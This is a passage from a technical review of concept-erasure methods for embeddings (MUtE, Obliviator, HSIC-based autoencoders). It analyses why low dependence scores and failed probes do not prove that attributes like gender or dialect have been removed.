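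So a separable concept can always be made independent with the minimum loss if all the probabilities are known and the eraser can use randomness. The eraser must also store its first output for each input and reuse it, because anyone who erased the same item twice and received outputs 1 and 2 would know that it was the 0.7 item, and therefore its class.

### From known probabilities to real embeddings

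*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* first tests its erasers on data with known probabilities. The researchers placed two groups of points in three dimensions, gave each point a probability, and drew 10,000 samples from each group. They estimated information with classifiers, which can only give a lower bound. When the groups had matching probabilities, whether uniform or Gaussian, the perfect erasure function reached the theoretical limit, with zero measured information about the concept and H(X|C) bits about X. When the probabilities differed, the measured information about the concept was still zero, but some utility was lost. INLP and LEACE kept much of the information about both X and the concept, while FaRM and KRaM removed the concept but lost much of the other information. These results confirm the theory in a setting that meets its assumptions.

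The tests on real data removed gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from embeddings of online comments. The comments came from Jigsaw, a toxicity dataset, and mentioned one of six religion groups. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which the paper calls GPT-4 embeddings, turned each comment into 3,072 numbers. According to the paper, its method left less information about religion than FaRM, KRaM and a solver from the privacy literature, at similar utility. It plots these comparisons but gives no table of leakage. The true distribution was unknown, so the team estimated it by kernel density estimation, which spreads a little probability around each observed point. In 3,072 dimensions, any realistic sample leaves nearly all of the space empty, so the theorem's guarantee does not carry over.

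The assumption of finite support is reasonable for a vocabulary, which has a fixed list of words. It helps much less with biographies or comments, where nearly every text is new. Each biography occurs about once in a training sample, so all the men's biographies are equally probable, as are all the women's. With equal numbers of each, any pairing of men's and women's biographies would make gender independent of Z on the sample. But the pairing would be a lookup table that doesn't cover new biographies. The paper's algorithm also needs concept labels as well as vectors, and those labels are often unavailable when an eraser is in use.

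### Predicting the class in order to remove it

Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, addresses both problems. MUtE, short for Maximum Utility-preserving Erasure, appeared in September 2026 and works with continuous vectors. It handles a new vector as follows:

1. A classifier, the router, predicts the class from the original vector.
2. MUtE rotates the vector, using the same rotation for every class.
3. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within the predicted class, then converts the rank to the corresponding value on a standard bell curve.
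4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, 70 times for the biographies and 150 times for tweets.

With perfect routing, these steps drive every class towards the same Gaussian distribution. Each class's map is invertible, but two vectors from different classes can be mapped to the same point.

The method also determines which points to pair. Its first round aligns the class medians, so it pairs a man's vector with a woman's vector roughly one class difference away. Saillenfest checked the pairs by turning vectors back into text for 628 short biographies, this time using the true labels. Of the gendered words in the output, 85% matched the new gender, compared with 46% after a simple shift between class averages. However, the pairs could differ in more than gender. In one biography, "he" changed to "she", but a college in Pennsylvania also changed to one in South Carolina.

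The theory assumes that every class has positive density everywhere in the space and that the router never errs. These assumptions cannot both be true, because no router can always be right where classes overlap. Saillenfest acknowledges the overlap and treats the perfect router as an idealisation.

Router errors can leave gender detectable after erasure, as an invented one-dimensional example shows. Men's values follow a bell curve around −2 and women's a bell curve around +2, both with standard deviation 1. The router classifies everyone below zero as a man and is right 97.7% of the time. The map for men adds 2 and the map for women subtracts 2, so perfect routing would put both groups on the same curve around zero. But the 2.3% of women who lie below zero receive the men's map, so they land just below +2 instead of below −2. Practically everyone below −2 is now a man, and by symmetry practically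 everyone above +2 is a woman.

The best probe on these values is right only 52.3% of the time overall, but it is almost always right for the 2.3% of people whose values land beyond −2 or +2. These people's original values were the most typical of their gender, and the router classified them correctly. Their new values reveal their gender because the people of the other gender who would have landed in the same range were mapped elsewhere. With a router that is right 81% of the time, the same calculation gives the best probe an accuracy of 65%.

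MUtE refits its maps after every round, which can repair some of this damage. Saillenfest describes the conflict using a class's distance from the Gaussian target. Each round reduces that distance by the amount perfect routing would achieve, minus a penalty for misrouted points. The penalty is large where a misrouted vector is very improbable under its assigned class, so MUtE sets a minimum estimated density of 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the penalty finite. This does not guarantee that the classes will match.

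In two-dimensional tests with 2,000 points per class, 20 rounds of MUtE brought the probe to chance, whether the classes were initially 94% or 81% predictable. On real text, fresh probes also performed at chance, predicting gender with 53.2% accuracy on the biographies and dialect with 50.2% accuracy on a balanced set of tweets. MUtE reduced occupation accuracy from 80.0% to 70.2%, while FaRM and KRaM reduced it to 55.4% and 51.2%. On the tweets, sentiment accuracy was 71.0% with MUtE, slightly lower than the results of about 73% with FaRM and KRaM.

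The fairness results contradict the reading of 53.2%. Saillenfest also reports demographic parity, which compares how often the occupation classifier predicts each occupation for men and for women. The classifier's predictions depend only on Z, so if Z were independent of gender, the difference would be zero apart from sampling noise. On 98,344 test biographies, MUtE lowered it only from 0.572 to 0.391. These figures must be sums over the 28 occupations, because the average difference cannot exceed 0.071. Guessing gender from the predicted occupation alone would therefore be right at least 56% of the time. The erased vectors were evidently not independent of gender, and the gender probe missed information that the occupation classifier revealed.

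Two details of the evaluation may explain the miss. The probes trained for at most 20 passes at a low learning rate. Saillenfest also stopped the erasure rounds once a probe on validation data fell to chance accuracy, which favours erased vectors on which that kind of probe fails.

### How separable are gender, dialect and toxicity?

A probe's accuracy before erasure gives a lower bound on separability, since a better probe might find less overlap. The figures differ widely between concepts, and even between vectors from the same texts:

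| Concept | Vectors | Accuracy before erasure | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Biographies, BERT and two larger models | At least 99.4% | 53.7% |
| Gender | Biographies, last token in Llama-2-7B | 78.1% | About 54% |
| Toxicity | Prompts, last token in Qwen2.5-7B | 86.8% | 50% |
| Dialect | Tweets, encoder trained to detect mentions | 71.5% | 50% |
| Dialect | Tweets, encoder trained on sentiment | 64.5% | 50% |

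The two dialect figures come from Elazar and Goldberg's small recurrent networks before adversarial training, and the others from Simai and colleagues.

Gender in the first row is almost fully separable. An error rate of 0.6% leaves at most 0.053 bits of uncertainty, so the vectors hold at least 0.94 of the 0.996 bits. This is partly because the text still contains the pronouns that supplied the gender labels, and the vectors for the two larger models in that row average over all the tokens, so every pronoun contributes. The lower figure for Llama-2-7B comes from the same collection of biographies, but uses a single vector at the end of a text with a fixed cue appended.

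The toxicity figure probably overstates how separable the concept is in ordinary text, because the team removed prompts with intermediate scores. Dialect shows the most overlap, but those encoders were small and were trained on a different task. A large language model may well separate the dialects better.

In theory, overlap between classes lowers I(X;C) and therefore the minimum loss, so erasing dialect should lose less than erasing gender. But overlap also causes more routing errors in MUtE, which stop its class-by-class eraser from matching the distributions.

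### What correlation with other content costs

The minimum of about one bit for gender says nothing about which information has to go. Suppose we care about a task label Y, such as occupation. If Z is independent of C, the argument that gave the bound on X also gives

I(Z;Y) ≤ H(Y|C) = H(Y) − I(Y;C).

The maximum information that Z can carry about occupation is reduced by the amount that gender reveals about occupation. Independence also limits accuracy, because any prediction from Z must have the same distribution for women as for men. If there are equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and women make up 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons, then 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses. An occupation classifier on Z must still predict "nurse" equally often for both genders, so its error rates for the two groups average at least 40%. No independent representation can support more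 than 60% accuracy here, even if the original text states the occupation.

The 28 occupations in Bias in Bios are less extreme. If the true occupations of men and women differ about as much as the predictions from untouched vectors do, a gap of 0.572, the same argument caps accuracy at about 87%. Classifiers on untouched vectors reach only about 80%, so this cap does not by itself explain the drop to 72.3% that Simai and colleagues report at their strong setting, or to MUtE's 70.2%. Some of that loss may come from the methods, but the original classifiers could also have been relying on gender to guess occupations.

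Simai and colleagues varied the correlation directly in a simulation. They drew three independent random numbers for each example and assigned the example to one of four equally common classes. The class ranged from being unrelated to the numbers to being fully determined by which quarter of the distribution contained the first number. A fresh probe on the erased vectors stayed near the chance level of 25% throughout. The second and third numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The first became gradually harder to recover as its correlation with the class grew, though most of it could still be recovered at moderate correlations. Erasure thus removed little beyond what independence required, but the vectors had only 16 coordinates, three of which were the original numbers.

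In the toxicity data, the content correlated with toxicity is the topic, which alone predicts toxicity 71.4% of the time. An eraser that keeps all 20 topics distinguishable must therefore leave at least 21.4 points of leakage, so achieving independence requires making the topics harder to tell apart.

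## What does a low dependence score prove?

Two recent erasers, Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues, aim for independence by training a network to lower HSIC, a kernel-based measure of dependence. Estimating HSIC from a sample doesn't require training a probe, but independence requires its population value to be zero, and training lowers only the estimate. A low estimate on held-out data rules out strong dependence that varies slowly relative to the kernel's width. Finer-grained dependence can remain, and training may even favour it.

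### From covariance to HSIC

HSIC extends covariance. Suppose we code gender as (1, 0) for men and (0, 1) for women, and tabulate the covariance of each number with each coordinate of Z. This table is the cross-covariance matrix. Akbari and colleagues add up its squared singular values, which measure how strongly directions in the two spaces vary together. The sum is zero exactly when the classes have the same average vector, as they do in the XOR pattern, so it tests only for linear guardedness.

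To detect such patterns, we can replace the directions with functions: a function f of the erased vector and a function g of the label. If f(Z) and g(C) have nonzero covariance, the variables are dependent, so f and g are known as witness functions. They need some restriction, because an arbitrary f could spike at every woman's vector in the sample and covary with gender even if the two were independent. HSIC therefore takes f from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions built from a kernel, and fixes its norm at 1. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

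k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²).

A function with a small norm in this family changes little over distances much shorter than σ, the bandwidth.

The kernel's value is the inner product of two feature vectors, which here are infinitely long. The cross-covariance operator holds the covariances between the features of Z and those of C, and HSIC is the sum of its squared singular values. The estimate from n examples needs only the kernel:

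HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH)/n².

K is the n-by-n table of similarities between erased vectors, L is the same table for labels, and H subtracts averages. Take a concept with two equally common classes, and let L be 1 for two people with the same label and 0 otherwise. The formula then becomes

HSIC ≈ ¼ (average similarity within classes − average similarity between classes).

For the XOR points and a bandwidth of 1, the average similarity is 0.509 within classes, counting each point's similarity to itself, and 0.135 between them. This gives an HSIC of 0.093, so the score detects the pattern that covariance missed. HSIC also equals one eighth of the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which is the squared distance between the two classes' average feature vectors. So results about telling two samples apart also apply to erasing a two-class concept.

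A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions have the same average feature vector. Gretton (2015) proved in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* that the cross-covariance operator is zero only under independence if the kernels on both variables are characteristic and translation-invariant and meet some mild technical conditions. The Gaussian kernel qualifies. A characteristic kernel on only one variable is not enough in general. In Gretton's example, points are spread evenly around a ring, with a characteristic kernel on the horizontal coordinate and a linear kernel on the vertical one. The coordinates are dependent, but the vertical coordinate averages zero at every horizontal position, so HSIC is zero. Erasure avoids this problem on the label side when the label has finitely many values. Every function of such a label is a weighted sum of indicators,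 so a kernel that only records whether two labels are the same is sufficient.

### How Obliviator lowers the score

Obliviator works in rounds. Each round takes a set of vectors Xⁱ, starting with the original X, and produces a new set for the next round:

1. Train a small encoder, with one hidden layer of 256 units, to turn Xⁱ into Zⁱ. Its loss is the estimated HSIC between Zⁱ and the concept, minus weighted HSIC terms between Zⁱ and the variables it should preserve. These are X, Xⁱ and, if available, the task labels Y.
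2. Look for functions of Zⁱ that covary most strongly with X, Xⁱ and Y, among those with zero sample covariance with the concept. This is an eigenvalue problem, so standard linear algebra solves it exactly.
3. Discard the functions whose eigenvalues are below a threshold, which for the biographies is one ten-thousandth of the largest. The values of the remaining functions become the coordinates of Xⁱ⁺¹.

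In symbols, the first step minimises

trace(K_z H (K_c − τ₁K_x − τ₂K_xi − τ₃K_y) H)/n²,

where each K is the similarity table of the variable in its subscript, and the weights τ set how much each kind of preservation counts.

Akbari and colleagues alternate between training an encoder and solving an eigenvalue problem because HSIC combines many singular values into one total. Optimising only this total tends to remove weak but useful patterns along with the concept. Solving the eigenvalue problem makes those patterns prominent again before the next encoder is trained. When the team trained a single encoder without the later steps, gender and occupation accuracies fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before erasure was complete.

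The zero-covariance condition in step 2 does not make the new vectors independent of the concept. Each function has zero covariance with gender, but a probe may combine several of them, as it does in the XOR pattern. The step can't add information about gender either, since Xⁱ⁺¹ is a function of Zⁱ. Information about gender can be removed only when the encoder merges people of different genders or when step 3 discards functions. Step 3 can discard a great deal. *MANCE* (2026) notes that the eigenvalue problem determines the output's dimension, so Obliviator may not preserve the dimension of the original vectors. In one run on fine-tuned BERT vectors, Akbari and colleagues had only three coordinates left at an intermediate stage.

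They acknowledge that they solve a non-convex problem numerically and that a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure is still an open problem.

### The conditional autoencoder and its theorem

Simai and colleagues use HSIC only to remove the concept and a different term to preserve everything else. Their encoder e turns X into a code Z of 512 numbers. A decoder d then tries to rebuild X from the code and the true concept label. Training minimises

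average ‖X − d(Z, C)‖² + λ HSIC(Z, C).

Giving the decoder the gender label separately makes the two goals compatible. The code doesn't have to include gender, and the reconstruction term favors codes that keep whatever else distinguishes one biography from another.

The team argues that HSIC is a poor measure of preservation. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible change to Z, but HSIC depends on distances relative to the kernel's bandwidth. Obliviator works in part by maximising HSIC between X and Z, which can therefore favour patterns that suit the kernel over patterns that carry more information.

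Their theorem starts from a model of the data, X = f(U, C). Here U stands for all the content of a text apart from the concept, U and C are independent, and f is one-to-one. If the decoder always rebuilds X exactly and Z is independent of C, then

I(X;Z) = H(X|C) = H(U).

Z then keeps as much information about X as any representation independent of C can. That maximum is H(X|C), and an independent Z falls short of it by H(X|Z,C). The shortfall is zero here because Z and C together determine X.

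The data model makes the strong assumption that each class is a relabelled copy of the same U. This guarantees that the class probabilities match and that a deterministic eraser can pair them without extra loss. Real concepts rarely satisfy this assumption, since occupation correlates with gender and topic with toxicity.

For erasure, it matters more that the theorem assumes independence. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover "convergence of the finite, non-convex training procedure itself". They also prove an approximate version, but only for preservation. If the reconstruction error is small and f has a stable inverse for each value of the concept, then U can be recovered with a small error. They do not prove that a small HSIC implies small leakage, and this cannot be proved without further assumptions about the remaining dependence.

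### Small numbers and small samples

The simplest way to lower the score is to shrink the vectors. If an eraser divides every coordinate by a million, a kernel with a fixed bandwidth gives nearly the same value for every pair of vectors, and HSIC falls almost to zero. The division is reversible, so Z carries as much information about gender as before. Simai and colleagues use this argument in a proof that HSIC doesn't determine mutual information. To prevent this shrinking during training, they scale each code to length 1 before computing the score. Akbari and colleagues also normalise each vector.

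Normalisation prevents uniform shrinking but allows a single coordinate to shrink relative to the others. For example, suppose one coordinate is +0.001 for men and −0.001 for women, and the other coordinates are independent of gender. With a bandwidth of 1, HSIC is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, but a probe that first rescales each coordinate to the same spread would classify everyone correctly.

Such a small value can go undetected in a finite sample, because even independent data score above zero under trace(KHLH)/n². For a balanced concept, they score about (1 − k̄)/2n on average, where k̄ is the average similarity between two erased vectors. With a k̄ of 0.58 and Simai and colleagues' batch size of 16,384, their average score is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, about 44 times the 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ that the gender coordinate would then contribute.

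A permutation test gives the score a proper baseline. It shuffles the labels many times, which destroys any real dependence, and checks whether the true labels score higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) notes that this test is valid at any sample size, meaning that it raises false alarms no more often than its stated rate. But the test can still miss a real dependence.

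The test also requires data the eraser was not trained on. An eraser that memorised a one-to-one pairing of the women's and men's training vectors would score zero on those vectors, yet it might still separate new biographies perfectly by gender. A training score well below the level for independent data is therefore a sign of overfitting.

The sample must also resemble the population. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of African-American English among happy tweets from 50% to 80%, with the opposite shares among sad tweets. When they had reduced race accuracy to 55%, sentiment accuracy was 74.5% with even shares and 57.8% with the most uneven ones. They attribute the loss to a biased estimate of HSIC. Some of the loss would have occurred even with a perfect estimate, because race and sentiment were correlated in the skewed data, so removing information about race also removes some information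 about sentiment.

### A strong dependence with a score near zero

More data and careful testing would not solve every problem, because a characteristic kernel can assign almost no weight to a strong dependence. Consider an erased representation with one coordinate and two equally common classes. Let φ(z) be the standard normal density, and let the class densities be

p₊(z) = φ(z)(1 + cos 10z) and p₋(z) = φ(z)(1 − cos 10z).

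Both classes' distributions are bell curves cut into stripes about 0.31 wide, and one class is dense where the other is sparse. Their total probabilities differ from 1 by e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², which is too small to matter.

The best probe predicts the first class wherever cos 10z is positive. The total variation distance between the classes is the average of |cos 10z| under the bell curve. Since the cosine completes many cycles across the curve, this is almost exactly 2/π, or 0.637. The probe's accuracy is therefore

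1/2 + 0.637/2 = 81.8%.

Z carries 0.44 bits about the class, nearly half of the 1 bit available.

To find the squared discrepancy, we can describe the densities by their frequencies. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 compares the class averages of cos ωz and sin ωz at every frequency ω and weights the squared differences by a standard normal density in ω. The classes differ by 2φ(z) cos 10z, and the Fourier transform of this difference is

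exp(−(ω − 10)²/2) + exp(−(ω + 10)²/2).

It has one peak at 10 and another at −10, where the kernel's weight is tiny. We square the transform, multiply it by the weight and integrate. Each peak contributes e^(−100/3)/√3, and the cross term is negligible. Hence

squared discrepancy ≈ (2/√3) e^(−33.3) = 1.155 × 3.34 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵.

HSIC is one eighth of the squared discrepancy, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. It is above zero, as the theorem about characteristic kernels requires, but no realistic sample would be large enough to detect it. With 8,192 examples per class, the sampling noise in an estimate of the squared discrepancy is about 9 × 10⁻⁵, more than 20 billion times the true value. The noise would shrink to the size of the true value only at about 200 trillion examples per class. A nearest-neighbour probe, however, would find the stripes with a few thousand labelled examples.

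The bandwidth has an enormous effect. For a general σ, the same integral gives

(2σ/√(2 + σ²)) exp(−100σ²/(2 + σ²)).

| Bandwidth σ | Squared discrepancy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 1 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.2 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 0.086 |

A bandwidth of 0.2 would make the stripes obvious, but both teams set the bandwidth with the median heuristic, which commonly uses the median distance between pairs of points. The two classes together form an ordinary bell curve, so that distance is 0.95 and the heuristic selects a bandwidth close to 1. At that bandwidth, the squared discrepancy is still only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

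A narrower kernel has the same problem with finer stripes. If the stripes follow cos 100z, a bandwidth of 0.1 gives 3.5 × 10⁻²³. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) proves more generally that, for a broad class of kernels, the discrepancy between clearly different distributions can be arbitrarily small. Its construction also uses high-frequency differences.

The bandwidth also cannot shrink indefinitely. Once it is much smaller than the distance between neighbouring vectors, each vector counts as similar only to itself, and the estimate equals 1/2n for a balanced concept, whatever the vectors contain. A very wide kernel detects little more than differences between class averages, which linear erasure already removes. Akbari and colleagues found that narrower kernels erased more aggressively, and they think this may be because those kernels react to spurious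 dependencies. They also found that results were stable across a broad middle range of bandwidths.

Choosing the bandwidth from the data also complicates the theory. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) proved that estimates of HSIC converge for a fixed kernel, but its authors knew of no such result for a kernel whose parameters come from the same data. Simai and colleagues recompute the bandwidth for every batch, with a minimum of 0.05.

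### Random Fourier features

Both erasers usually train on an approximation to the Gaussian kernel. An exact similarity table for a batch of 16,384 has 270 million entries and takes up about a gigabyte, and it grows with the square of the batch size. Random Fourier features avoid the table by drawing a limited number of frequencies from a distribution set by the kernel and comparing the classes only at those frequencies. For a bandwidth of σ, that distribution is normal with standard deviation 1/σ in each coordinate. Simai and colleagues use 16,384 features, while Akbari and colleagues use several thousand in the first round and 1,500 afterwards.

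*Sketching for Large-Scale Learning of Mixture Models* (2016) quotes a theorem that a translation-invariant kernel is characteristic if and only if its frequency distribution covers the whole space. The approximate kernel uses only a finite list of frequencies, so it is not characteristic. Two classes can therefore differ greatly and still score exactly zero, even with unlimited data.

We can see how by replacing the bell curve in the striped example with the density (1 − cos z)/πz², whose Fourier transform is zero at all frequencies above 1 in absolute value. With the same stripes, the Fourier transforms of the two classes differ only at frequencies between 9 and 11 in absolute value. If none of the drawn frequencies falls in that range, the approximate score is exactly zero, even though the best probe is right 81.8% of the time. At a bandwidth of 1, the chance that any one draw falls there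 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

*Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures* (2015) shows that a distance built on finitely many random frequencies fails for a large class of distributions. It proposes smoothing the Fourier transforms before comparing them, so that each comparison draws on a range of frequencies. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) shows that a permutation test with a fixed number of features misses some differences even as the sample grows without limit. If the number of features also grows, however slowly, the test eventually detects any fixed difference.

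An eraser can get a similar benefit by drawing new frequencies for each batch. The approximate score then equals the exact one on average, and no frequency is permanently excluded, as it could be with a fixed list. But the eraser still rarely draws high frequencies, because it draws them in proportion to their weight in the Gaussian kernel. At a frequency of 7 in the original striped example, the difference between the classes is about as large as the sampling noise in a batch of 16,384, and it is smaller at lower frequencies. A standard normal draw lands beyond 7 in either direction about once in 390 billion draws. With 16,384 new frequencies per batch, that would happen about once in 24 million batches, and the useful frequency would then be only one of 16,384.

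The random-feature approximation seems to do little harm beyond that of the kernel itself. Simai and colleagues trained their eraser with random features and with exact similarity tables at three batch sizes on all three datasets. At matched settings, utility accuracy minus concept accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, and neither version was consistently better. The exact HSIC on held-out data was also indistinguishable. Because both versions rely on the Gaussian kernel, this comparison can't reveal dependence that the kernel misses.

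### Is the remaining dependence likely to be smooth?

Stripes like these rarely occur in nature, and Akbari and colleagues rely on that. They assume that any dependence between the vectors and the concept has a smooth structure. They argue that some such limit is unavoidable, because without it some function would always show a spurious dependence in a finite sample. A neural network probe also has to learn from limited data, which makes very fine patterns hard to find. A low held-out HSIC is therefore relevant evidence if the only threat is an ordinary classifier trained on a moderate number of examples.

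The assumption is reasonable for the vectors that a language model produces, but much less so for vectors that an optimiser has altered to lower HSIC. Training removes coarse-scale dependence because it raises the loss, but fine-scale dependence barely affects the loss, so training does little to remove it and may convert coarse dependence into fine. The small gender coordinate also shows that "smooth" is a narrower condition than it sounds. A single cut-off at zero is enough to read gender from that coordinate, but the answer has to change over a distance of 0.002, which counts as rough for a kernel with a bandwidth of 1.

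Akbari and colleagues warn of this kind of risk in their own method, where too much pretraining can teach the encoder representations so complex that smooth witness functions no longer constrain them. The simplified eraser, a single encoder with four hidden layers, may be an example. Their neural-network probes failed on it, but a support vector machine with a kernel only 0.22 wide still recovered gender about 80% of the time. Fine-grained dependence would explain this difference, although the neural networks could also have failed if training had never brought HSIC very low. The standard version of Obliviator has a shallower encoder and trains it for only 25 to 30 iterations per round, which probably limits how fine a pattern it can create.

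Smoothness also helps less as the number of dimensions grows. *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025) describes the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect between two densities. If the difference has smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives under control, and the vectors have d coordinates, this threshold shrinks with the sample size n as

n^(−2s/(4s + d)).

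For s = 2 and the autoencoder's 512 coordinates, the exponent is −0.0077, so increasing the sample from a thousand examples to a million lowers the threshold by only 5%. The number of random features needed for this rate grows as n^(4d/(4s + d)), which is about 4 × 10¹⁶ for n = 16,384. These are worst-case results, and real representations probably vary mainly along far fewer than 512 directions. Still, a smoothness assumption can support a claim of independence only if the degree of smoothness and the number of dimensions are specified.

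### A held-out test of independence

Simai and colleagues put their own eraser through a permutation test on held-out tweets. They computed HSIC with exact similarity tables, shuffled the labels 500 times, and rejected independence at the 5% level. They repeated the test on 20 separate subsamples at each of three sizes. The table gives the number of subsamples, out of 20, on which the test rejected independence:

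| Dataset | Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention | BERT, before erasure | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DIAL-Mention | After erasure | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| DIAL-Sentiment | BERT, before erasure | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DIAL-Sentiment | After erasure | 0 | 4 | 10 |

If the erased vectors were independent of race, the test would reject independence about 5% of the time, or in about one of 20 subsamples. The chance of at least ten rejections would be about 1 in 90 million. The test therefore rejects independence on both datasets, so the erasure was incomplete. The team did not run this test on Bias in Bios.

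Failing to reject independence can mean little when the sample is small. With 1,000 tweets, the eraser passed all 20 tests, but with 5,000, the same eraser failed at least half of them. Someone who stopped at 1,000 tweets could have accurately reported that the vectors showed no detectable dependence on race, but the report would have been misleading.

Simai and colleagues emphasise that the remaining dependence takes thousands of samples to detect. Held-out HSIC fell sharply, by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-Mention and 67 on DIAL-Sentiment. But HSIC is a squared quantity, so if the remaining difference between the classes had the same shape as the original one, an 84-fold drop in HSIC would mean only about a 9-fold drop in the difference. If erasure had also made the difference finer, the true reduction would be smaller still.

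The HSIC test used here also needs thousands of samples. A nearest-neighbour probe, which reacts to fine local structure, beat chance by about 7 points on DIAL-Mention after erasure. On 1,000 held-out tweets, that lead would be more than four standard errors above chance, yet the HSIC test never rejected independence with 1,000 tweets. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it had also learned from a separate set of labelled training tweets, but an attacker could train a probe in the same way.

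## How strong must a probe be before its failure counts as evidence?

A nearest-neighbour probe detected race in vectors that had passed all 20 HSIC tests, but probes can miss a concept too. A score at chance shows only that one kind of classifier, with one training budget and one sample of labelled vectors, did not detect the concept.

In an extreme invented example, an erased vector has 100 coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and the class is the product of 50 of them. The vector determines the class, so it carries a full bit of information about it. A neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units is large enough to compute the product, but training is very unlikely to find the right weights. Any function that omits one of the 50 coordinates is unrelated to the class, so a partly correct solution does not lower the loss. Nearest neighbours also fail, because even the closest vector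 in a realistic sample differs in dozens of coordinates. Yet someone who suspected a product could identify the 50 coordinates by solving a system of linear equations, using little more than 100 labelled vectors.

Language models are unlikely to store gender this way, but the example shows that no fixed list of probes can prove independence and that a probe can fail even when its architecture is large enough.

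### Information that a family of probes can use

In *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made the choice of probe part of the definition of information. They start from a family V of probes, each of which assigns a probability to every class. The family must include probes that ignore the vector and always give the same probabilities. H_V(C|Z) is the lowest expected logarithmic loss that any probe in V achieves from Z, and H_V(C) is the lowest that the constant probes achieve. The V-information is the difference:

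I_V(Z→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|Z).

If V contains every possible probe, V-information equals mutual information. A smaller family cannot give a higher value. For linear probes, V-information is zero exactly when Z is linearly guarded, so the XOR pattern has one bit of mutual information but no linear V-information.

The data processing inequality does not apply to V-information, so processing can increase it. If we first multiply the two XOR coordinates, the linear V-information rises from zero to one bit. Similarly, after Akbari and colleagues compressed the output of their simplified eraser, their neural networks began to recover gender.

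V-information has advantages over accuracy because researchers must name the family of probes when they claim erasure, and because it counts changes in probability that are too small to change the predicted class. But a trained probe gives only a lower bound on V-information, since training may miss the best probe in the family. In the example with 50 coordinates, the V-information for the 100-unit network is one bit, but the estimate from a trained network would be roughly zero. An overconfident probe can also have a worse loss than a constant prediction even when its accuracy is above chance, so researchers should calibrate its probabilities on validation data before estimating V-information.

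### How many labels a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how quickly a probe learns as well as how well it finally performs. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels. In their online code, the sender transmits a first block of labels without compression. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

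L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | its vectors),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of classes, and each term in the sum uses the probe trained on all the earlier blocks. The two researchers also describe a variational code, which counts the cost of describing the probe's weights as well as the labels.

Suppose two erasers each allow a probe to reach 60% accuracy on a balanced concept, but the probe needs 100 labels to get there with the first eraser and 7,000 with the second. At 60% accuracy, a calibrated probe that is equally confident in every prediction uses an average of 0.971 bits per label. Sending 7,200 labels then takes about 6,994 bits with the first eraser and 7,194 with the second, compared with 7,200 bits without a probe. The final accuracy is the same, but an attacker with 500 labels could predict the concept better than chance only with the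 first eraser.

Voita and Titov found that a probe could be about as accurate on random synthetic labels as on real linguistic ones, while description length differed between the two and was more stable than accuracy. Memorising labels already transmitted does not shorten the code for the next block. Description length still depends on the family of probes and how they are trained, so it cannot prove independence either.

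### The probes behind recent results

Many earlier papers on erasure used the default neural network in the software library scikit-learn, which has a single hidden layer of 100 units. Three recent evaluations use different probes:

| Evaluation | Neural-network probes | Other probes | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MANCE* | Two layers, 128 hidden units, up to 200 training steps | None | One new probe per erasure step |
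| Akbari and colleagues | Two hidden layers of 128 units | Support vector machines with seven settings | Highest of ten runs |
| Simai and colleagues | Five hidden layers of 128 units, up to 200 passes through the data | Support vector machines and nearest neighbours, as a separate check | Highest of three restarts |

Simai and colleagues call their five-layer network strictly stronger than scikit-learn's default. On their 512-number codes, it has about 131,000 weights, compared with about 51,000 for the default. But a larger network doesn't always recover more. Akbari and colleagues also tried a five-layer network on the biographies, with three runs, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, using 100 trees with maximum depths of 15, 20 or 25. The usual set of two-layer networks and support vector machines recovered more information about gender than either alternative.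 Part of that advantage may come from taking the highest of ten runs instead of three.

The best kind of probe also varies across datasets. In the separate check by Simai and colleagues, nearest neighbours recovered the most about the concept on Bias in Bios and DIAL-Mention, while a four-layer network recovered the most on DIAL-Sentiment. Their main results use only the five-layer network, so the extra probes are important evidence, particularly for DIAL-Mention.

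The evaluation in *MANCE* has a different weakness, because it tests the eraser with a smaller and less trained version of the classifier that the eraser was designed to defeat. The eraser trains a network to predict the concept, edits the vectors to make its predictions less accurate, and retrains the network every eight rounds. This network has 512 hidden units and 800 training steps, while the probe that measures leakage has 128 units and at most 200 steps. The probe also stops early if its validation performance fails to improve three times in a row, so it may miss patterns that take longer to learn. *MANCE* acknowledges that its leakage scores depend on a fixed probe protocol and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

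### When a probe finds something other than the concept

High training accuracy is not evidence of leakage, because a probe can memorise its training labels, especially when the vectors have many dimensions. The largest model in *MANCE* produces vectors with 5,376 dimensions, and the probe trains on 7,200 of them. By Cover's counting theorem, a linear classifier can fit almost every random labelling of that many points in that many dimensions, provided the points have no special alignment. A neural network can do the same in fewer dimensions.

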